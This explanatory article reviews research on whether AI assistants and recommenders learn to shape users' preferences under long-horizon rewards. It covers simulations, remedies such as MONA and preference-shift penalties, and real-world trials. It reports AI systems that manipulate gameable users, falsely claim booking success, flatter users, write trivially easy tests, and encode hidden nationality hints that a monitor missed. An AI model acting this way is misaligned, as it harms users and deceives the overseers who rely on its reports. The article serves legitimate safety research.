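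Most simulated partners in shaping experiments have no such mechanism, so they can be poor predictors of how people behave. The language model that ShapeLLM exploited cooperated in more than 99 per cent of rounds with a player that almost never cooperated. People cooperated in only about a third of rounds with extortioners that would have returned cooperation more than half the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the games had different payoffs and the language model had been through thousands of rounds of training. Even so, using the first figure to predict the second would have produced a large error.

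User simulators are language models that play the user of an assistant. Most are assistants themselves, and their training biases them towards being clear, thorough and helpful, which users often are not. In 2025, Tarek Naous, Philippe Laban and colleagues instead trained a model on the user's side of conversations. GPT-4o succeeded on 74.6 per cent of a set of maths and coding tasks when an ordinary assistant model played the user, but on 57.4 per cent when the specially trained model did. The researchers also found that better assistant models were worse at simulating users. Both success rates come from simulations, so they show that the choice of simulator can change a result by 17 percentage points, but not how close either result is to what real users would get.

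A simulated user who agrees more readily than real people do makes influence look easier than it is, and an assistant trained on it may never learn what to do when someone objects. If the simulated user never gives up, long-horizon training will favour plans that take many sessions to work, and real users may quit before then. If the simulated user's habits also stay the same between sessions, the assistant gets no practice with people who notice its influence and adjust.

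### Which people are easiest to shape

Imprecision and variety make people harder to shape mainly because they make people harder to learn about. More training data or a more capable learner should reduce both problems, as RILI's recovery with the survey rules suggests. But a better learner might predict a person's refusal perfectly and still be unable to overcome it except by offering better terms.

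Reciprocity doesn't protect people from every kind of influence. People who answer cooperation with cooperation are hard to exploit but easy to lead towards an outcome that suits both sides. Training an agent on the students in the 60-round experiment would have favoured generosity, because generosity earned the most. The same habit of reciprocating that defeats extortion lets a generous agent influence people. An agent can also use that habit against them, as in the study by Dezfouli and colleagues, where the trustee repaid investors well until they trusted it and then cut its repayments.

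Resistance may also depend on what people can see. In the prisoner's dilemma, people saw each of the other player's moves and could work out that player's earnings. In the game of Chasnov and colleagues, they saw only a bar showing their own cost, and they moved to the outcome that was best for the machine while responding almost optimally. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the display made the difference. To test this directly, researchers could repeat the bar experiment with a second bar showing the machine's cost and see whether people still moved to the same outcome.

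## What theory and simulation predict for assistants

A chat assistant is a language model trained to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many users return to the same assistant, so the hidden-strategy model applies with few changes. Each visit is one interaction. The strategy z(i) covers what the user asks for and how they judge the replies, and the strategy dynamics f describe how one visit affects the next, including whether the user returns.

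### When an assistant should learn to shape its users

An assistant can be expected to learn to shape its users when four conditions all hold: (1) its reward spans several visits; (2) users' later behaviour depends on its replies; (3) some habits users might form earn it more reward than others; and (4) training shows what the same users did later after different kinds of reply.

A program that plays thousands of games against one partner meets the last condition almost automatically, but an assistant may not. Much of its training relies on paid annotators who rate individual replies, and their ratings don't show whether users come back. Even records of returning users may not reveal a small effect. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 40 users per kind of reply to distinguish a return rate of 50 per cent from one of 80 per cent, and about 39,000 to distinguish 50 per cent from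 51. A service with millions of users has enough data to detect either difference.

Developers choose how much of the future a reply gets credit for.

| Reward | What training credits to a reply | What the assistant gains by influencing |
|---|---|---|
| Per reply | The rating of that reply | The rating |
| Per conversation | All ratings until the conversation ends | The user's next messages and later ratings in the same conversation |
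| Per returning user | All ratings at this and later visits | Whether the user returns, what they ask for and how they rate it |

Take an invented assistant that can give a full answer or a partial one. Users rate a full answer 1.0, and half of them come back. They rate a partial answer 0.7, but it leaves them with something to ask, so 80 per cent come back. The assistant's reward is the rating, and it earns nothing more from a user who has left. If it always answers in full, it can expect

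1 + 0.5γ + (0.5γ)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5γ)

from each new user, where γ is the discount factor per visit. If it always answers in part, it can expect 0.7 / (1 − 0.8γ). The two are equal when 1 − 0.8γ = 0.7 − 0.35γ, which gives γ = 2/3.

| Discount factor | Always full | Always partial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 2/3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 2.50 |

A partial answer lowers the rating by 0.3 and raises the chance of another visit by 0.3. The assistant therefore gets more reward from partial answers when the discounted value of another visit, including any later visits, is more than 1. This happens when γ is above 2/3, and users then get a worse answer on every visit. The assistant also meets all three conditions for shaping: its users return more often, it gets more reward, and the same learner with γ at 0 gives full answers.

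How training combines ratings matters as much as the horizon. If people ask their follow-up question in the same conversation and training adds up the ratings, reward per conversation also favours partial answers. If training averages the ratings instead, full answers score higher than partial ones, 1.0 to 0.7, at any horizon. But an average also rises when people who give low ratings leave, so the assistant could raise its score by driving them away.

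A company might also add a bonus to the assistant's reward for each user who returns. Even a myopic assistant would then prefer the partial answer once the bonus exceeded 1. Retention is already a training target elsewhere. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a short-video recommender with a huge audience that is trained on retention. Like the designers of SILI, designers who add such a bonus have chosen the influence themselves, though they may not have thought of it that way.

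The same numbers can also give the opposite result. Suppose that users rate a flattering reply 1.0 but only 50 per cent return because the advice turns out badly, while they rate an honest reply 0.7 and 80 per cent return. The assistant then learns to be honest if γ is above 2/3 and to flatter if it is below. The prediction is that long-horizon training favours whatever brings back users who rate well, and whether this is good for them depends on why they return.

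### Learners that change their own data

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a program's data that the program itself causes. In a service with users, the program may change who uses it, as when partial answers keep some users coming back, or change what the same people want. An assistant could raise its average rating in either way without answering any question better.

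They also showed that a program can learn to do this without receiving any reward in the usual sense. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one number, the other became less variable at the next step and so easier to predict. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but reduced the error later. Ordinary training almost never produced these high guesses, but they often appeared once the researchers added the outer procedure from their prisoner's dilemma experiment.

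Their simulated news recommender had both kinds of shift built in. It predicted which article a user would click and put it at the top. Users who liked the top article became more loyal to the service, and the others drifted away. Seeing a topic at the top always raised a user's interest in it. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The outer procedure made both the audience and its interests change faster.

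Because the researchers programmed these shifts, the simulation can't show how strongly real news feeds affect people. But it is relevant to how companies choose between versions of an assistant. A company that tests several versions on the public and keeps the one with the best ratings is running an outer procedure of this kind, even if it trained each version on single replies.

### Recommenders that gain by moving preferences

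Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. At each step, the recommender showed a selection of items and the user picked one. The user's tastes then moved slightly towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy, a rule the researchers took from a theory in economics. The researchers also made users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so that a recommender could increase engagement, measured by how well the chosen items matched users' tastes, by shifting their tastes there.

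A recommender trained on long-run engagement moved users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. It scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for a myopic version, which pushed users the same way but much less. Most of the change therefore depended on the long horizon and counts as shaping, while the rest is influence without shaping.

As with the news recommender, the researchers designed the simulation so that the agent could gain by influencing its partner. They say that not every real setting will offer such a gain, and that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The simulation shows that a standard learning algorithm can find and use such an opportunity when one exists.

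### Whose preferences should count

In the model of Xie and colleagues, the partner's strategy affects the agent's reward, but what counts as success is clear, such as blocking a puck. An assistant's reward is supposed to measure how well it serves the user, as judged by the user. If the assistant changes what the user likes, it also changes the standard by which it is judged.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made her first request.

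To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of reinforcement learning. They write θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The assistant's action can change θ as well as the state of the world s:

(s′, θ′) ~ T( · | s, θ, a)

Each state of mind θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another. If no single policy is best under every θ the person might reach, the model provides no neutral way to decide what the assistant should do.

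In their simplest case, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, the total is positive from the third step on. Yet the original Bob would reject the whole sequence if he could judge it, while the converted Bob would reject being left alone.

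A theorem generalises the case. Suppose a person can be in one of two cognitive states, and a certain action moves them irreversibly from one to the other. If the average reward per step after the move is even slightly higher than the best average available without it, the move is optimal over a long enough horizon. Any reward lost in making the move is lost once, while the gain adds up over later steps. The theorem covers only incentives, and a learner may still fail to discover the move.

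Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including two of their own, for choosing which of a person's states of mind to use when judging the assistant's actions, and they find problems with all eight.

| Who judges | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The assistant gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so persuasion pays even over a single step |
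| The person at the start | The assistant may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the assistant | The assistant gets no credit for helping people develop in better ways |
| The person at each moment, but only if the assistant leaves their development unchanged | Doing nothing may be the only policy left |
| The person at each moment, with no weight on the future | Influence that works at once still pays |
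| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version, each of which must find the assistant at least as good as its absence | Doing nothing may be the only policy left |

Judging an assistant by a person's initial preferences has risks. The assistant gains nothing from changing those preferences in itself, because later ones don't count, but it may still change them while pursuing something else. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that serves this initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however much he comes to hate it.

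Some of these rules describe existing practice. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training language models on human feedback is close to judging by the person as they are at the end, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it has already affected them. They acknowledge that they use toy examples, which show that each rule can fail but not how often it would fail with a real assistant.

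### Training on simulated users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what an assistant learns from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Another language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and in most tests a second copy of Llama played the user and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They retrained the assistant on both groups, collected new conversations with it, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

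| Setting | What simulated users rated well | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk, one reply | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip or a table, two replies | Anything but news that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, argue against the trip, or carry on as if it had never tried to book |
| Advice on trying something risky, two replies | The conversation after they had tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
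| Political questions, one reply | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although almost all of them went against the model's safety training and the method had no special way to explore. Versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also learned them. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicines from her pharmacy. The trained assistant called the plan clever and told her how to keep the stock records straight.

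An assistant predictably learns to please users who reward bad advice, but real users of a therapy chatbot would often prefer hard truths. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with most users giving sensible ratings. The rest, whom they called gameable, rated harmful encouragement highly. The assistant could see notes about each user, which suggested that the gameable users were gullible or overdependent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

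If 2 per cent of users are gameable, an assistant that treats everyone alike gains from harmful replies only if each gameable user adds at least 49 times as much reward as each other user takes away. An assistant that can tell users apart loses nothing with the other 98 per cent, so it benefits from even a small gain with gameable users. The cue need not relate to gullibility. In a further test with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the assistant learned even faster than it had from the original notes. When the openings were identical and the assistant had to identify gameable users by talking to them, it still gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

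Standard safety tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) missed most of this behaviour, and the trained models often scored no worse than before. When 2 per cent of the users in training were gameable, the scores did not differ at all, as one would expect if the tests don't contain the cue. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75 per cent of the data.

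The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. But in the booking setting, it caught the false claims of success and missed a subtler tactic, so the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk people out of booking. In the therapy and political settings, it removed many of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned from the borderline ones that got through.

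When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Training had not used written reasoning, so the distortion came from rewarding the replies. The researchers treat this evidence with caution, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its reply.

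### What the simulated users leave out

How far these results apply to real users depends first on whether any of them give such ratings. The feedback came from prompted language models, which have the weaknesses of user simulators already described. Some of the scenarios were also contrived, since the booking tool always failed and users who tried something risky tended to have a good time. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough, and their 2 per cent experiment supports this. But the experiment doesn't establish that this minority exists among real users, that it is as easy to recognise as the simulated one, or that its ratings are as consistent.

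The more serious limit for the question of shaping is that every conversation ended after one or two replies and no user returned for another. In the therapy and political settings, the assistant learned to predict which kind of reply each user would approve of and to target users accordingly, which would work just as well if users never changed. Only the advice setting comes close to shaping, because a reply affected what the user did next, the user's actions affected their later ratings, and training counted the ratings of both replies. A version that credited each reply only with its own rating would have shown whether the later ratings taught the assistant to hide the dangers.

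Williams and colleagues trained assistants on conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the assistants did not become noticeably more harmful. They attribute this to their learning method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. This is plausible, since longer horizons give a learner more opportunities to influence the user, but their experiments didn't show it. They did show that rewarding single replies was enough to produce harmful influence.

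### Shortening the horizon

Myopic training is the most direct remedy. It works in the example with the returning user, where the assistant answers in full with γ at 0, but it makes things worse in the version with flattery. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a similar example in which misleading headlines raise clicks today and disillusion people later. A myopic recommender keeps using such headlines, whereas one with a longer horizon stops because it accounts for the later loss. According to the same paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

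Carroll and colleagues distinguish three effects of a longer horizon. It allows kinds of influence that take many steps, it leaves time for later gains to make up for an early loss, and it makes delayed losses count. The first two are reasons for a short horizon and the third is a reason for a long one, and which matters most will differ by kind of influence. A short horizon also makes an assistant less useful, since an assistant that gets no credit for later outcomes has less reason to ask a clarifying question or build up an explanation over several replies.

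A developer would also have to control selection between versions, for example by sending each user to a randomly chosen version at every visit. This applies Krueger and colleagues' rotation method to an assistant. The method failed in their simulated news recommender, the simulation closest to this case.

### Penalising changes in preference

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 proposal keeps the long horizon but adds a penalty for changing users' tastes. The researchers measured change against two baselines, users' initial tastes and the tastes users would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random, which they call natural shifts. They trained the recommender to choose items that would suit users' current tastes and both baselines, giving all three equal weight.

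| Recommender | Engagement by current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty kept users much closer to where they would have been. It also reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent, to below that of the plain myopic one. The gains in the other two columns are partly to be expected, because the penalised recommender was trained on exactly those quantities. They show that it could learn to satisfy the standards, but not that the standards match what users would want.

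A real company can't look up its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a network to infer them from 7,500 recorded histories and then trained recommenders on that network. Judged by the simulated users' true tastes, the penalised recommender did almost as well as before. The network ranked the recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the score of the one without a penalty, predicting a total of 7.17 over the three measures when the true total was 3.36. Such an overestimate could lead a designer to approve a system that shifts users' tastes more than predicted.

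It is usually harder to estimate what would happen without an assistant than without a recommender. A designer can roughly approximate having no recommender by showing items at random, but random replies are not a workable substitute for having no assistant. The designer would instead have to estimate how someone's views would have developed if that person had used a search engine, asked a friend or had nobody to ask.

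### Removing the incentive without freezing the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose leaving people free to change while ensuring that the agent gains nothing by changing them. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to say what we want it to be and easy to damage on purpose. Training then ignores any effect that an action has on reward through the delicate part.

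To do this, the designer picks a default action and works out how the person's preferences Z would develop if the agent took it. The score for any other action a is the reward it would bring if Z had developed that way. In the returning-user example, the designer treats the decision to return as delicate and fixes its probability at some value q. A full answer is then worth 1 + qγV and a partial one 0.7 + qγV, where V is the value of another visit. The full answer scores 0.3 higher at every discount factor γ, and the assistant can still plan ahead in other respects.

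The method removes an assistant's incentive to change people, but the assistant may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need the delicate part to be stable, meaning that it suffers little harm unless someone tries to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives a lot of fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be stable in this sense. If they aren't, an assistant with no incentive to mislead people could still mislead them regularly.

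The other obstacle is practical, because no experiment can measure the quantities the method needs beyond a single step. The designer would have to observe how a user responds to the consequences of one reply while their preferences develop as though they had received a different one, which cannot happen. The designer therefore has to simulate it with a causal model of the user, and the model's accuracy limits how well the remedy works.

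### Approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, let an overseer supply the foresight. The agent learns to choose the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. Nothing that happens later enters the sum. The agent can learn a plan of many steps if the overseer sees the point of each one. Training gives it no reason to learn a plan whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

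Three experiments tested this on problems in which an agent can cheat over several steps. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned reward if it passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. In the second, a model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from its own summary. Nationality perfectly predicted the right decision in the data, and ordinary training taught the model to hint at it through the tone of the summary, which a monitor failed to notice. In the third, a small grid world, an agent could block a camera with one box and so collect the delivery reward twice. Agents trained with MONA did none of these things. They earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs in the programming task.

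None of the tests involved users whose preferences change, so the case for assistants rests on analogy. In the returning-user example, the overseer would have to approve of partial answers before the assistant learned to prefer them. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found that the protection fails if approval depends on outcomes. When they scored each loan summary by letting a frozen model finish the task and checking the decision, hints about nationality reappeared in the summaries. Developers of an assistant could easily make this mistake by learning the approval score from records of who returned. With γ at 0.9, another visit is worth up to 2.25 after discounting. If the score includes that value times the chance of a return, a full answer scores about 2.13 and a partial one 2.5, so an assistant that maximizes only its immediate score still behaves as if it were planning for later visits.

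MONA does nothing to prevent flattery within a single reply, as its inventors say, and an agent still gains by impressing the overseer. It also won't find good strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good. For that reason, its inventors advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also contrast their approach with a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues, which tries to reduce flattery by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge a reply. A traveller who saw that they would arrive at the airport without a ticket would not reward an assistant for falsely confirming the booking. This helps with single replies, but it makes approval depend on outcomes again. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues would keep approval independent of outcomes and look for other ways to catch flattery.

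### Influence that people ask for

A complete ban on influence would rule out much of what people want from an assistant. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the examples of teaching and therapy, which are meant to change the person. A good tutor gives a hint instead of the answer and accepts the student's annoyance, expecting them to manage more on their own next month. This has the same form as the partial answer in the returning-user example.

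So we can't tell from the numbers whether an assistant is teaching someone or misleading them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the arithmetic describing Bob's turn to conspiracy theories could also describe a change that most people would welcome. Their strictest rule requires every version of the person to prefer having the assistant to not having it. This rule would allow a tutor whose student wants to learn now and is glad of it later, but would forbid one whose student resents every lesson at the time, even if the student is then grateful for the rest of their life.

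An overseer can use approval to permit some kinds of influence and not others. They can score a hint above an answer when the user has said they are studying, and the answer above the hint when the user just needs the answer. The designer's choice of reward also matters. A tutor rewarded for return visits loses reward when a student has learned enough to stop coming, but a tutor rewarded for the student's score on an independent exam does not.

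## Evidence from assistants that real people use

The returning user was imaginary, and the assistants that Williams and colleagues trained talked only to other language models. With real users, researchers have mostly tested the three conditions for shaping one at a time. Randomised trials show that an assistant can change people's later attitudes and stated preferences, though usually only slightly or briefly. Companies have shown that training an assistant on users' reactions produces more of the reactions that the training rewards. Evidence is missing for the last condition, that an assistant learned a behaviour because it changed the same users later.

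### Trials that followed people over time

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or no assistant. Over three weeks, people with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three assistants were GPT-4o with different instructions. A second step removed any remaining validation from the neutral assistant's replies.

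Each week, people rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assistant and to close friends and family. They remained more inclined to go to friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering assistant than with the neutral one, a small effect (about 0.19 standard deviations). People with the flattering assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70, or 0.20 standard deviations), although they spent as much time with others.

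The first of these results may not reflect a change in people, because the weekly question asked about the particular assistant someone had been using, and a person can prefer a more agreeable assistant without having changed. The difference also appeared early and then held steady, as one would expect if people were rating the product. Satisfaction with friends doesn't have this problem, but it was an exploratory measure. People who used the flattering and neutral assistants did not differ significantly on the other three main outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and self-regard). The last survey came at the end of the three weeks, so the trial can't show whether either difference lasted after people stopped using the assistant.

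Users felt slightly more understood by the assistant as the weeks went on, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering assistant. This result is less prominent but is better evidence that people changed, because the assistants followed the same instructions throughout and kept no memory of earlier conversations. The increase must therefore have come from the users, perhaps because they trusted the assistant more or chose different things to talk about.

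*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live experiment in which 800 people talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat their actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The paper attributes its results to sycophancy, but a difference between the two groups could come from the criticism as much as from the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral assistant, which separates the two influences and may be one reason the effects they found are small.

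Other trials varied the topic or style of conversation. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned some people personal topics and others impersonal topics, and let the rest choose. Before and after the 28 days, they asked participants whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They report that emotional support from the AI shifted people's preferences even when people had not chosen that support.

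*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared models that sought a relationship with the user and models that avoided one. Over a month, the relationship-seeking models improved people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points more than the others. This benefit shrank over successive sessions, while people's attachment persisted. After a month, the researchers found no benefit to wellbeing. A developer who rewarded improvements in mood would therefore see the reward fall over time, but one who rewarded return visits might not.

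*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomised 625 users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Those who abstained became less lonely and socialised more, and the researchers surveyed everyone again two weeks after the main trial. This design measures the effect of assistants as a whole, including the time they take up, so it can't link the loneliness to anything developers trained the assistants to do.

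The direction of cause is unclear without random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower wellbeing, through reduced contact with people. But people may turn to a chatbot because they are already withdrawing from friends. Nearly two thirds of the original users also did not return for the second survey.

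### Models trained to change attitudes

Persuasion experiments come closer to the third condition because some used people's changes of attitude as the training signal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for an assigned side of a political issue with 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used the results in two ways to make some of the models more persuasive.

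One method was to train open models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, so that the models would imitate what had worked. This added 0.26 points to the average change in attitude, an increase that was not statistically significant.

The other used a reward model, a program that scores possible replies. From 56,283 conversations, a copy of GPT-4o learned to predict how far a person's attitude would move, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With h for the conversation so far and c for a candidate, the reply was

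c* = the c that maximises R(h, c)

where R is the reward model's prediction. The persuading model's own parameters did not change at this step, so the system selected among replies the model could already write. R predicts an outcome measured after the conversation, so it can credit a reply for what it leads to several turns later. But it had learned from conversations without any such selection, and its predictions therefore assume that the remaining turns will be ordinary ones.

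This selection added 2.32 points on open models. It raised the effect of a small 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.63 points on average on commercial models, with no gain in one experiment and 0.80 in another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models produce more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. For comparison, instructing a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

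When the reward model chose the open models' replies, conversations contained about one more checkable claim each, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive.

Among the studies of real users, this is the clearest case of a system selecting its behaviour for its effect on people. However, the researchers rewarded that effect directly, as Dezfouli and colleagues did in their choice task. The experiment shows that a system can learn to influence people when influence is the goal, but not that it would learn to do so when rewarded for something else, such as good ratings. The training was also myopic if each conversation counts as one interaction. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per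 cent of the immediate effect remained, but those conversations took place before the persuasion training, so it is unknown whether the extra 2.32 points lasted.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared commercial models with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. They instructed the models to supply information but did not train them to persuade. The models moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Much of this advantage came from how much the models wrote. A model limited to human message length and speed only tied with coached debaters. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and talking to a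 canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the same people again, typically ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

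This decay would make lasting influence hard for a model to learn. If a developer rewarded the model for people's attitudes ten months after a conversation instead of immediately after it, the effect it could learn from would be about a seventh as large. Detecting that effect equally reliably would take roughly 46 times as many people, because the number needed grows with the square of the reduction. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

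### What companies have rewarded, and what they got

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more flattering. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

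OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with changes involving memory and newer data, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effects of these changes, so the ratings likely contributed to the flattery but are not its proven cause.

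The checks before release also missed the problem. Users in small trials seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI went ahead on the strength of their response, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No formal test measured flattery. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If that diagnosis is right, the flattery came from myopic training.

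A longer horizon could have entered in one way, through OpenAI's trials with users, which also track usage patterns. Choosing between versions based on the results could act like Krueger and colleagues' outer procedure. But that procedure worked over many rounds of selection, and a single decision to release one update is a much weaker version of it.

Meta has published a more controlled test. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people leave on about one in a thousand messages from the company's assistant. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much this prediction counted alongside helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to them.

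| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger gain in hearts is fairly secure, but the smaller one is less so because the researchers randomised users and then treated every prompt as independent in their test. A few people who leave many hearts could produce a difference of that size.

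The trained versions became more cheerful. Their biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. In one conversation, the version with the most weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

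Meta's assistant learned to wrap up conversations, as one would expect from a reward that doesn't count anything after the current reply. An assistant that had learned to keep people talking would instead act like the long-horizon assistant in the example of the returning user, which leaves something for the user to ask about next time.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of their link with retention. A person whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. This may only be because people who like the assistant are more likely both to send hearts and to keep using it. The 28 per cent gain from training raised the share of messages with a heart from 0.1 per cent to 0.128 per cent. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the same estimate implies that this rise would increase the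 odds of staying by only about 0.02 per cent. The researchers did not train on retention itself, which they describe as difficult to model, but they list it among the signals to explore in future.

### Signs of regret in real conversations

Trials and product tests measure averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when the paper came out. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rated the conversations and summarised the patterns.

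The raters looked for conversations that could lead someone to believe something false, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential. The raters also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or expressed regret.

| What the raters found | Share of conversations | Number in 1.5 million |
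|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% | about 1,140 |
| Signs that beliefs had been distorted | 0.048% | about 720 |
| Signs of actions against the user's own values | 0.018% | about 270 |
| Signs of distorted moral judgements | none found | 0 |

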